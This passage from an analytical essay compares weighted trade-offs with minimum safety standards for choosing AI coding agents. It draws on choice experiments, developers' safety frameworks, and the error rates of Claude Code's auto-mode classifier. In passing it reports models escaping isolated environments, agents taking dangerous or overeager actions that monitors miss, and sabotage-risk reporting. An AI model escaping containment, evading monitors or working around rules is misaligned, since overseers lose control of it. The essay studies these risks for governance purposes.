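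A positive K means preferring the lottery with an even chance of the worst on both attributes (expected utility 0.5) to the other lottery (0.2). A positive K is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice, even though it penalizes the dangerous agent heavily. Someone whose main concern is to avoid an agent that is both useless and dangerous would choose the other lottery and have a negative K. Neither formula suits a person who refuses to trade any safety for capability. That person needs a minimum safety standard instead.

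The choice of formula can change the decision when one attribute has most of the weight. With a safety weight of 0.92, the weighted sum selects A, the read-only assistant. The second formula keeps the same ratio of safety to capability if k_S is 0.46 and k_T is 0.04, but K is then about 27, and D scores highest at 0.76 while A falls to 0.45. The second formula would better suit a manager who cares mostly about safety but sees little point in a safe agent that does almost nothing.

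Keeney and Raiffa's formula requires that the utility curve for one attribute keep its shape whatever the levels of the others, and that the trade-off between two attributes not depend on a third. The second condition could fail if the company added staff time as an attribute. With plenty of staff free to restore deleted files, the company might accept more harms for each extra completed task than it would otherwise.

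In practice, a weighted sum may be enough. The X-TOS class used Keeney and Raiffa's formula with five attributes and got a K of 0.07, a result McManus and Ross call indistinguishable from a weighted sum. Even after the user drastically revised his weights, K rose only to 0.28.

### Working out weights from choices

In a *discrete choice experiment*, people choose between complete options and never state a weight. Researchers then look for the weights that best explain the choices. The usual model gives each option a value, such as V = b_T × T − b_H × H for an agent that completes T percent of tasks and causes H harms, and assumes that people choose the option with the higher value more often, but not always:

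probability of choosing D over E = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_D − V_E))

Suppose the company shows its managers many pairs of agents, and the best fit is b_T = 0.1 and b_H = 0.4. D then has a value of 5.5 and E has 4.9, so the model predicts that managers would choose D about 65% of the time. The ratio b_H/b_T gives λ = 4, which also makes D the best choice.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) used such choices to measure a trade-off between human oversight and capability. 3,000 US adults imagined that an AI model would diagnose a rash from a photograph. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits varied in the model's accuracy, whether a clinician was present, and who had approved the model. A clinician's presence made people 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a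 visit. Compared with a model worse than a general practitioner, a model as good as one added 19.1 points, and a model better than a specialist added 32.5.

The weight of performance again depends on the range considered. Over its full range, the model's performance counted for more than clinician oversight. But improving a model from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than clinician oversight did. A hospital whose model already matches a general practitioner could therefore be misled by the statement that patients value performance more than oversight.

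Surveys that describe options only with labels are even less useful for setting weights. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between regulatory proposals, some aimed at safety and others at innovation. People chose the safety proposals 12 percentage points more often. The proposals did not specify how much safety or innovation each would deliver, so the result shows that people leaned toward safety but not how much weight to give it.

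The same caution applies to rankings of which attributes matter most. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 discrete choice experiments and found that effectiveness was the most important attribute in 17 of 30 applications. The review calculated an attribute's importance from the difference in utility between its best and worst levels, so a researcher can make an attribute look more important by giving it a wider range. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the measure to describe preferences within each study and do not compare its size across studies.

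Very severe harms are also hard to handle in choice experiments. Gros, Kester and colleagues, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (2025), asked 89 people, mostly Dutch students, what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. They never offered a choice between a death or serious injury and a minor injury or none, because they expected everyone to avoid the worse harm and ignore the other attributes. Their model handles such cases with a fixed rule and uses weights only when both options are in the same class of harm. It therefore has no exchange rate between the two classes, and a developer would need one to decide how much minor harm to accept for a small reduction in the chance of a death.

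The model predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, whereas picking randomly between the two actions would get at most about half right. Some of its weights also look like noise. In the life-threatening scenarios, for example, a minor traffic violation by the car counted against an action more than a moderate one did. Choice experiments can do better, and Zhang and colleagues cite evidence of more than 93% accuracy.

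### How much the answers vary

The same person can give different answers to the same questions. McManus and Ross report a test by Spaulding, an MIT student, who gave one person the same lottery interview twice and also had them draw utility curves by hand on two occasions. The two interviews produced similar but not identical curves. The hand-drawn curves varied about as much and bent more gently. McManus and Ross believe this kind of noise is larger than any error in the lottery method itself.

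People can also misstate what they want. The X-TOS user's first answers gave a satellite's lifetime a weight of 0.1, the lowest of the five attributes. When he reviewed the data from that interview, he raised it to 0.3, the second highest. His first utility curve also assigned a four-year mission no more value than a two-year one.

The MIT group found about half of its potential interviewees unsuitable. Some could not take the imaginary situations seriously, and others were too close to part of the technical problem. McManus and Ross recommend interviewing someone who knows the users' needs and the technology but has no personal stake in either. An AI developer may struggle to find such a person, because the employees who best understand a safeguard are often the ones who built it. Screening people out could also bias the result if those who are comfortable with imaginary gambles feel differently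 about risk from those who are not.

Some people may have no clear preference to measure. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a choice experiment on 11 ethical principles for AI with 829 people in four countries. The largest group, 47% of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

The choice of method can greatly affect the weights. In *Discrete choice experiment versus swing-weighting*, Whichello, Smith and colleagues (2023) used both methods to ask each of 459 Dutch adults with diabetes about glucose monitors. Cost and precision mattered most under both methods. But the most important of the seven attributes had 14.9 times the weight of the least important in the choice experiment, and only 1.4 times with swing weighting.

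If the methods differed that much for the coding agent, with safety as the more important attribute, swing weighting would give safety a weight of 0.58 and select E, while the choice experiment would give it 0.94 and select A. The gap would probably be smaller for two attributes that people consider about equally important.

Whichello and colleagues consider the choice experiment more informative because it separated the attributes more clearly and participants found it easier. Neither finding is evidence that its weights are closer to what people want. Swing weights would be too even if people hesitated to give any attribute a low score, and weights from a choice experiment would be too uneven if people simplified hard choices by looking at only one or two attributes.

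### Small chances of catastrophe

McManus and Ross advise against lottery questions with very small or very large probabilities, because people misjudge such probabilities or react to them in biased ways. This is a serious limitation for AI, because some of the harms that most worry developers and regulators are catastrophic but unlikely.

If the company extended its harm scale to include a catastrophe, such as an agent disabling a hospital's computers, the interviewer would have to find the probability of catastrophe at which the manager would give up the agent's benefits. That probability might be one in 10,000 or one in 10 million. The X-TOS interview narrowed the user's answer only to a range five percentage points wide, which is too wide to distinguish these two probabilities.

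The interviewer could avoid tiny probabilities by working in steps, comparing a minor harm with a moderate one, the moderate one with a severe one, and so on. But the errors multiply. If the answer at each of four steps is 5%, accurate to within 2.5 percentage points, the product could be anywhere from 0.025⁴ to 0.075⁴, or from about one in 2.6 million to one in 32,000, an 81-fold range.

Even perfect answers would produce a score that is hard to use. With a catastrophe at 0 and the ideal outcome at 1, every configuration that makes catastrophe very unlikely would score close to 1. Scores also clustered near 1 in B-TOS, an earlier MIT satellite study, but there it was because one attribute dominated the formula and all the competitive designs were at its best level. Their scores ran from 0.99 to 0.99999. McManus and Ross say the ranking was still valid, but the scores were difficult to interpret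 and impossible to present.

### How precise does a weight have to be?

Defenders of utility analysis accept most of these criticisms. McManus and Ross reply that the aim is to learn about the user's preferences, which may be poorly formed anyway, and that no choice is final at this stage. They quote the engineers Otto and Antonsson, who argue that critics should give designers credit for some intelligence. A designer can go back and change the formula or the weights, as the X-TOS user did with the weights. This defence works when the person notices something is wrong, but it is weaker when someone adjusts the weights until a favourite option wins, or when a committee treats the score as an objective measurement.

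For public spending, UK government departments may use the method to narrow down a long list of options, but they must compare the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The Government Analysis Function says the score shows what a person should choose to be consistent with preferences they have already stated, and that it rarely captures every nuance of a decision.

An analyst can also do without interviews. The MIT researchers had no users to ask in their study of a space tug, a vehicle for moving satellites between orbits, so they invented five with different weights and utility curves and evaluated every design for each of them. McManus and Ross also mention "design by shopping", in which users browse the tradespace and choose a design without stating a formula. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* proposes an algorithm that suggests random mixes of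 deployments and needs only yes-or-no answers from the parties to look for one that everybody accepts. This method avoids weights, but it does not show which of several acceptable mixes is best.

A weight needs more precision the closer it is to a value where the winning option changes. In the UK guidance's worked example, option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising one criterion's weight from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others to compensate, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. In the coding-agent decision, E wins at any safety weight from 0.06 to 0.625, so a manager whose answers range from 0.3 to 0.5 does not need another interview. A manager who hesitates between 0.6 and 0.65 can set the weights aside and choose between D and E directly, by deciding whether completing 1,000 more of every 10,000 tasks is worth four more serious harms.

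## When should safety be a minimum standard?

Choosing between D and E still requires a judgment about how many extra completed tasks justify one extra harm. Most safety rules set a *minimum standard* instead of stating such a ratio. A minimum standard is a limit that a configuration must meet whatever its other merits. For example, US workplace safety officials require N95 masks to filter out at least 95% of airborne particles. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses that example to introduce a model in which a regulator bars any AI system below a set level of compliance.

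### Three rules for choosing a coding agent

The software company could choose between its six possible coding agents in three ways. It could set a weight λ for harms and pick the agent with the highest score, T − λH, as before. It could set a limit on harms and pick the agent within that limit that completes the most tasks. Or it could pick the agent with the fewest harms and use task completion only to break ties.

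Ranking safety first selects A, the read-only assistant, even though C would complete twice as many tasks with two more harms. Task completion matters only when options tie on safety, and exact ties are rare when a company measures harm finely, so it would hardly ever affect the choice. If the company adds "no agent" to the list, that option wins because it causes zero harms.

The agent chosen under a minimum standard depends on the limit. The company deploys C if the limit is 4 harms, D if it is 6 and E if it is 9. If the limit is below 1, no agent qualifies and the company deploys nothing. The rule is like ranking safety first, except that safety has priority only until harm is down to the limit, and after that only capability counts.

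### Every limit implies a price

By choosing a limit of 6, the company avoids four harms but gives up the ten percentage points that E would add, so it acts as if avoiding one harm is worth at least 2.5 points. It also accepts two more harms from D than from C to gain 15 points, so it acts as if avoiding one harm is worth at most 7.5 points. Every limit implies a similar range for the value of avoiding one harm.

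| Limit on harms per 10,000 tasks | Agent selected | Implied price per harm avoided (percentage points of tasks) |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 to just under 3 | A | above 15 |
| 3 to just under 5 | C | 7.5 to 15 |
| 5 to just under 9 | D | 2.5 to 7.5 |
| 9 to just under 40 | E | 0.1 to 2.5 |
| 40 or more | F | below 0.1 |

The same ranges of λ select each agent under a weighted sum. A manager who refuses to assign a weight to harm but sets a limit of 6 makes the same choice as one who sets λ to 5.

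The two managers may disagree when a new option appears. Suppose an improved classifier allows an agent to complete 92% of tasks with 7 harms. At λ = 5, this option scores 57 and D scores 50, so the second manager switches. The first manager's limit rules out the new option, so that manager keeps D and gives up 17 percentage points of task completion to avoid two harms, or 8.5 points per harm. But the same manager's earlier choice of D over C implied a weight of at most 7.5 points per harm, so no single weight fits both decisions. The limit may have a separate justification, such as an insurance policy that covers only six harms. If it doesn't, the company should recalculate the implied weight whenever its options change.

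### What a stricter minimum costs

*ML Compass* (Digalakis, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) treats choosing an AI model as a problem of this kind. A deployer such as a hospital wants the model most valuable to its users, given its costs and the minimum levels that regulators or internal reviewers set for qualities such as safety and transparency. Technology also limits the choice, because no model at a given cost can excel at everything.

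Digalakis and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the best combination has some qualities at the required minimum, some at the highest feasible level, and the rest in between.

An invented example shows why. A hospital rates medical assistants from 0 to 1 on accuracy (a), clarity of explanations (c) and safety (s). It values them at 7a + 3c + s, and the best technology it can afford satisfies

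a² + c² + s² ≤ 1.61

Because of the squares, each further improvement in one quality leaves less room for the others. If the regulator requires s to be at least 0.5, the best assistant has maximum accuracy (a = 1), the required minimum of safety (s = 0.5), and as much clarity as the remaining room allows (c = 0.6).

If the regulator raises the safety minimum to 0.6, clarity falls to 0.5 and accuracy stays at 1. Digalakis and colleagues call such an effect a spillover. The lower clarity could defeat the regulator's purpose if doctors need clear explanations to notice the assistant's mistakes. If better technology raises the limit from 1.61 to 1.72, clarity returns to 0.6. But safety stays at the minimum of 0.6, because the hospital gains more by using the progress to improve clarity.

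To apply the theory, Digalakis and colleagues condense many benchmark results into a few measures, estimate the frontier from existing models, and use records of past interactions to learn what users value. They then calculate an ideal profile and look for an available model that matches it, since a deployer usually can't change a finished model. When there are few products to choose from, the best match may be safer than the minimum requires, just as D causes 5 harms when the limit is 6.

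They tested the method on PRISM, which records how people with different preferences judged conversations with AI models, and on a set of medical conversations scored with criteria that physicians wrote for the HealthBench benchmark. In both cases, the recommended model could differ substantially from the one ranked highest for capability. The tests show that costs and minimum standards can change the choice of model. Because the recommendations are based on predicted value, the tests don't show that a hospital following the method would get better results.

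### Which rule do developers follow?

Established risk management includes both trading safety against benefits and treating it as a minimum standard. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the general standard ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. This definition covers opportunities as well as harms, so it allows an organisation to trade one for the other. The safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 considers only harm. An organisation using it might set a goal such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life" and reduce the risk until it is acceptable.

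OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is close to the safety approach. OpenAI does not deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, announced the first model to reach the Critical level, in cybersecurity, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. The levels describe what a model can do, but whether its safeguards are sufficient remains a judgement, because the framework has no equivalent of a limit of six harms.

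In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves between stages. A model can be safe enough for a sealed test environment but not for employees. The protections also change as models improve. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses involving tools, because an incident in July showed that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the rules themselves.

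Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds, and the company has to judge the remaining risk acceptable before it releases a model that reaches one. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to defining in advance which risks they will accept, allowing a safety margin, and proceeding only if a model's risks are acceptable. The code therefore has the form of a minimum standard but leaves much of the choice of level to the companies.

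An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* similarly allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below a threshold or if the company had put the required safeguards in place. If Anthropic could not introduce those safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines a minimum standard with a trade-off. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already has, so the minimum is based on the company's past practice. For its decisions as a whole, Anthropic must publish regular Risk Reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, but the policy doesn't specify how much benefit would justify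 a given level of risk.

Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

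This ranking doesn't have to make a model as limited as the read-only assistant, because each of these conditions has a yes-or-no answer. If an agent has five plans for a task and four of them respect the off-switch and the rules, those four tie on control, and the agent can choose the most useful one. In this case, ranked priorities and a minimum standard give the same result. They would differ if "more control" meant more approvals, because the model could then always increase control by asking for one more.

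### What if rivals ignore the standard?

Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer paused, the world might end up less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research.

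The argument can be checked with the coding agents. Suppose the company offers D, with 5 harms per 10,000 tasks, and a rival offers F, with 40. Some customers would leave for the rival unless the company switched to E, which causes 9 harms. Let q be the share of tasks they would take with them. For every 10,000 tasks, the total harm is

with D: 5(1 − q) + 40q = 5 + 35q

with E: 9

Relaxing the standard reduces total harm only if q is above 4/35, or about 11%. Whether q is that high is an empirical question, and the company profits from a high estimate. The rival can make the same calculation about a third developer, so each relaxation may look justified while the whole industry becomes less safe.

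OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections. The change must not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. The last condition would do little to constrain OpenAI if the rival were very careless. If the rival's system caused 40 harms, OpenAI's could cause 39 and still meet the condition. Most of the protection therefore depends on how OpenAI judges the added risk.

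In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind likewise wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

Anthropic's policy requires extra work when the company relies on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems already pose. The company must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge any risks that are significant in absolute terms. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that this gives Anthropic a way to say publicly that industry-wide risk is too high.

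Three commitments in the policy depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a model that could automate AI research, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can |
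| One rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford to copy | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, where the pressure to relax would be greatest. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A developer can be stricter than its written rules, but customers and regulators cannot count on this.

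A common minimum for all developers would remove much of the reason for these clauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes risk assessments, outside testing and "speed limits" to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. OpenAI says it will work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. Either approach requires agreement on who may set the standard, and any company could still withdraw from a voluntary one.

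### Do limits resist pressure?

A fixed limit can protect a decision from the people who would benefit from changing it. Under a limit of 6, a product team that wants to release E has to ask openly for an exception. If the company instead weighs harm against capability using λ, the team only has to argue that harms are slightly less serious than assumed, because lowering λ from 3 to 2 is enough to justify E. Setting the limit before anyone sees the test results makes it harder to choose one that suits a favourite product.

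Limits are also easier to check. An auditor needs to know only whether the harm rate is below 6, not the company's preferences. Precise procedural rules have the same advantage. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that one round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline.

Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed testing. That may have been a good decision, but it shows that a developer can change a limit it set for itself. The company also revised its threshold for AI that automates AI research in April and July this year, and acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to define. Anthropic at least publishes a log of these changes, whereas a change in how heavily managers weigh safety in their own minds would leave no record.

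A limit loses its advantage in auditing if applying it depends on judgement. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

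Developers are increasingly replacing fixed lists of safeguards with arguments that a system is safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a goal. An argument can address new kinds of risk that a list would miss, but competent reviewers can disagree about whether it is strong enough. Anthropic plans to commission an outside review about once a year, but that review will check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe.

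### Cliffs and unrewarded safety

A limit treats nearly identical risks very differently. Lowering it from 5 harms to 4.9 rules out D and reduces task completion by 15 percentage points. One remedy is to apply a penalty only to harms above the limit. With a limit of 4 and a penalty of 5 points for each harm above it, D scores 75 − 5 = 70, while C and E both score 60, so the company would accept D's small excess. But this weakens the limit, because any excess becomes acceptable if the agent is useful enough. Another remedy is to replace one large step with smaller ones by using several thresholds with increasingly strict safeguards, as OpenAI does with High and Critical.

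Once a configuration meets a limit, reducing harms further also doesn't count in its favour. Suppose a new sandbox completes 84% of tasks with only 2 harms. Under a limit of 9, the company would still choose E, which completes one percentage point more but causes seven more harms. If the company treated each harm as equivalent to losing more than about 0.14 percentage points of task completion, it would choose the sandbox.

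Regulators face the same problem. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, greater compliance costs a developer more, so a developer that gains nothing from exceeding the threshold has no reason to do so. The paper proposes that developers compete for a reward given to models that are more compliant than their peers. Amodei argues that reputation already provides some reward, because job candidates and customers favour responsible companies and rivals then copy them. He says Anthropic encourages new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices attracted them. Reputation rewards only practices that outsiders can see and care about, and Amodei accepts that competition also pushes companies to be less responsible.

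A more basic objection is that nobody knows where the limits should be. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI risk. In 2024, Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict how large a safety margin to leave below a capability threshold, and removed its requirement for a specific margin. Some laws instead base thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, which is easier to measure but only loosely related to harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties, depends on such thresholds, but the company's own *Preparedness Framework* does not.

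Trading safety against capability doesn't avoid this problem, because the company still has to estimate the harm from every option, and must also set an exchange rate between harm and capability. With a limit, it needs only enough evidence to tell whether each option is above or below the limit. If the limit were 10 harms, the company could reject F, at 40, even if that estimate were three times too high. It would need much better evidence to tell whether E, at 9, is really below the limit.

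### Combining a limit with a price

A company can set a minimum safety standard to rule out unacceptable options, then weigh safety against capability to choose among the rest. Safin and Balta treat compliance requirements in a similar way. Laws and security policies set hard limits on agency by restricting which data and systems an agent may use, and on autonomy by reserving some decisions for people. Designers can then compare the remaining configurations by how well they suit the work.

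The case for a minimum safety standard is strongest when nobody can undo the harm, or when the people deciding how much weight to give safety profit from giving it too little. If a company can restore a deleted file from a backup, the harm is mostly the cost of restoring it, so weighing that harm against the benefits of capability may be enough. A leaked customer password is harder to put right, and the customer had no say in accepting the risk.

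A limit also reduces the damage from a badly chosen λ. With a limit of 10 harms and λ = 5, the software company chooses D, as it would without the limit. Suppose a sales team later persuades the company to lower λ to 0.05. Without the limit, it would switch to F, the agent with no checks. Because F exceeds the limit, the company chooses E instead.

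## Who sets the weights?

If a sales team persuades its company to lower λ from 5 to 0.05, the team earns more from the extra completed tasks, but many of the extra leaked passwords belong to the company's customers. Utility elicitation takes one party's preferences as given, so the result depends on whose preferences the analyst uses.

### Where the weights are now

Several parties already set weights for a coding agent, usually without stating a number.

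| Party | Where it sets weights | What it gains | What it bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Default modes, classifier rules and thresholds | Sales | Damage to its reputation, some legal claims |
| Customer's administrators | Company-wide settings, such as blocked commands | More output from the staff | Lost data, claims from the company's own customers |
| User | Choice of mode, personal rules, wording of requests | Time | Damage to their own work, blame from colleagues |
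| Government | Orders and laws | Public safety, economic growth | Political blame for accidents or for lost growth |

The people whose data the agent handles are missing from the table because they set nothing, though they may lose the most.

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic and the user both shape how a classifier decides which of the agent's actions to block. Anthropic writes the instructions for working out what an action does and whether the user authorised it, and these are the same for everyone. They treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than permission, so a misunderstanding causes a delay instead of an unwanted change. Users can edit which places the classifier trusts, what it blocks and which exceptions it allows. Those who keep the default settings accept Anthropic's weights. By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in and has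 more than 20 blocking rules, covering actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and switching off logs.

An administrator can overrule both. When Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable because of the 30-day data rule, it decided for all of them how to weigh privacy against access to a stronger model.

### Inferring a weight from a decision

A party that never states a weight still reveals something about it by choosing. Auto mode's second stage lowers the false positive rate by 8.1 percentage points but raises the miss rate on overeager actions by 10.4 points. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the cost of missing one, and f the cost of a false alarm. Adding the second stage makes sense only if the false alarms it avoids cost more than the misses it adds:

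0.081 × (1 − p) × f > 0.104 × p × m

m/f < 0.78 × (1 − p)/p

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the right-hand side is 0.78 × 999, or about 780. In a million actions, the second stage prevents about 81,000 false alarms but lets through 104 more dangerous actions. Using the second stage makes sense only if missing a dangerous action is less than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

Anthropic could also have used no classifier, which would give no false alarms but miss every dangerous action. The two stages together stop 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly block 0.4% of harmless ones, so they are better than no classifier only if a miss is more than (0.004/0.83) × 999, or about five, times as bad as a false alarm. The two comparisons give a range for the weight, and that range depends heavily on p.

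| Share of actions that are dangerous | A miss costs at least (false alarms) | A miss costs at most (false alarms) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 77 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 7,800 |

According to Anthropic, a false alarm usually leads to a single retry. If each retry takes ten seconds, 780 of them take a little over two hours. A developer might restore a deleted branch in less time, but dealing with a leaked login token could take much longer.

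These bounds are rough. The two error rates come from different sets of actions, and the 10.4-point rise represents only about five of the 52 overeager actions. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 21 points, which puts the upper bound anywhere from about 2,500 false alarms down to 400. The calculation also leaves out the computation used by the second stage, and including it would lower the upper bound.

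Another omission, that false alarms can end the automatic mode, favors the second stage instead. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after 20 blocks in a session. False alarms would bring a session to that limit after about 235 harmless actions with the first stage alone, compared with 5,000 with both stages. Ending the automatic mode is worse than a retry, so the second stage could be worthwhile even if a miss did more harm than 780 ordinary retries.

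A more basic limit is that a user's choice of mode reveals only the product of p and m. A user who turns off all checks acts as if a miss is less than five times as bad as a false alarm, or as if dangerous actions are much rarer than one in 1,000. The user may also never have thought about it. Two people who think deleting a file is equally bad can choose different modes because they expect different numbers of deletions. Better measurements could resolve that disagreement, but they could not settle how bad a deletion is.

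### Answering for the machine's mistakes

People who agree on the estimates and on how bad each outcome would be can still disagree about a decision, because some of them will have to answer for it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE, starts with the self-driving taxis that Cruise ran in San Francisco. A 2023 report found that these taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than comparable human-driven ones. About a week later, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. A human driver would probably not have done that. California withdrew Cruise's licence, and its owner, General Motors, later gave up on self-driving taxis.

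Lehner and Yeo use the term *counterfactual miss* for an error that would not have happened without the AI. They illustrate its effect with invented figures for a cancer-screening clinic.

| Result per 1,000 patients | Clinician alone | Clinician with AI | Value of each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancer found | 145 | 160 | 2 |
| Cancer missed | 55 | 40 | −10 |
| False alarm | 180 | 160 | −1 |
| Healthy patient cleared | 620 | 640 | 1 |

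The average value per patient is 0.18 without the AI and 0.40 with it. But the clinician working alone would have found ten of the 40 cancers missed with the AI. The AI also helps find 25 cancers that the clinician would have missed. Clinics investigate missed cancers but rarely correct diagnoses, so Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers trace 80% of the ten errors to the AI and only 1% of the 25 successes. They add a penalty of 30 for each traced error, to represent lawsuits and accusations of negligence, and a reward of 5 for each traced success.

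With these and two smaller adjustments for healthy patients, the AI's value to the people responsible falls to 0.152, below the 0.18 they get without it, so the clinic would reject a tool that more than doubles the benefit. A penalty of 26 instead of 30 would reverse that decision, but the imbalance in what reviewers notice is a more general problem. Lehner and Yeo add that experts' own estimates would make this imbalance worse, because after an AI error people tend to believe they would have got it right.

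Similarly, in Anthropic's test, auto mode allowed six dangerous commands that testers had blocked, and blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers had approved. If managers heard about 80% of the six failures and 1% of the 800 successes, they would know of about five failures and eight successes, and auto mode would look similar to the testers' review.

The Cruise case supports the argument less clearly than Lehner and Yeo suggest. When California suspended the company's permits, the regulator also said that Cruise had misrepresented information about its vehicles' safety. A regulator that no longer trusts a company's reports has reason to act regardless of the accident rate.

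A party that sets weights to avoid blame can also be too lenient. A developer is unlikely to be blamed for harms that nobody can trace to its model, such as slightly speeding up an attack.

### Can the parties' preferences be combined?

In tradespace exploration, stakeholders set the preferences, and analysts should not substitute their own. Ross and colleagues have stakeholders choose the attributes and tell the analyst to list each stakeholder's attributes separately, with that stakeholder's own ranges and swing weights. This keeps engineers from making value judgments that look like technical decisions. But the only users of X-TOS were scientists, who would themselves have suffered from poor data. A coding agent can harm people who never use it, and the procedure protects them only if the analyst includes them as stakeholders.

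Separate lists also don't determine which configuration to deploy when the parties disagree. Suppose three teams vote on configurations C, D and E. The security team wants the fewest harms. The finance team wants no staff time spent on approvals. The engineers need network access and would like to approve plans.

| Team | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | C: sandbox without network access | D: classifier, and a human approves the plan | E: classifier alone |
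| Finance | E | C | D |
| Engineering | D | E | C |

Two of the three teams prefer C to D, two prefer D to E, and two prefer E to C. Whichever configuration the company picks, a majority of the teams would prefer a different one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that a better voting rule cannot remove this kind of problem in general. With at least three options and at least two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet these conditions:

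- if everyone prefers X to Y, the group does too;
- the group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how the individuals rank those two;
- no one person's ranking always decides the group's.

The theorem concerns rules that must work for every set of rankings, but many real disagreements are simpler. If the teams care only about completed tasks and harms, and each has its own λ, each has a favourite point on the frontier A, C, D, E, F and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction, so majority voting gives a consistent answer. With λ at 0.5, 5 and 10, the teams' favourites are E, D and C, and D beats every alternative because it is the middle team's favourite. Cycles can return when another attribute, such as staff time, divides the teams differently.

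Arrow's conditions also exclude information about how strongly people feel. If the teams can express their preferences as utilities on a common scale, the company can add the utilities up and choose the option with the highest total. This satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for utilities. In 1955 another economist, John Harsanyi, considered a group that is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. He showed that if the group and its members also follow the usual consistency rules for choosing between lotteries, the group has to use a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but his theorem does not provide the weights.

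Interviews do not provide a common scale either. A finance team that finds every option tolerable and a customer who could lose their savings would both give 0 to their worst option and 1 to their best. Adding those scores would count a mild preference as much as a desperate one. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result still holds if each person has their own utility scale and the scales cannot be compared. Someone therefore has to judge how much one party's loss matters relative to another's, and anyone who treats every party's 0-to-1 scale as the same makes that judgement without discussing it.

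### Asking the people who bear the risk

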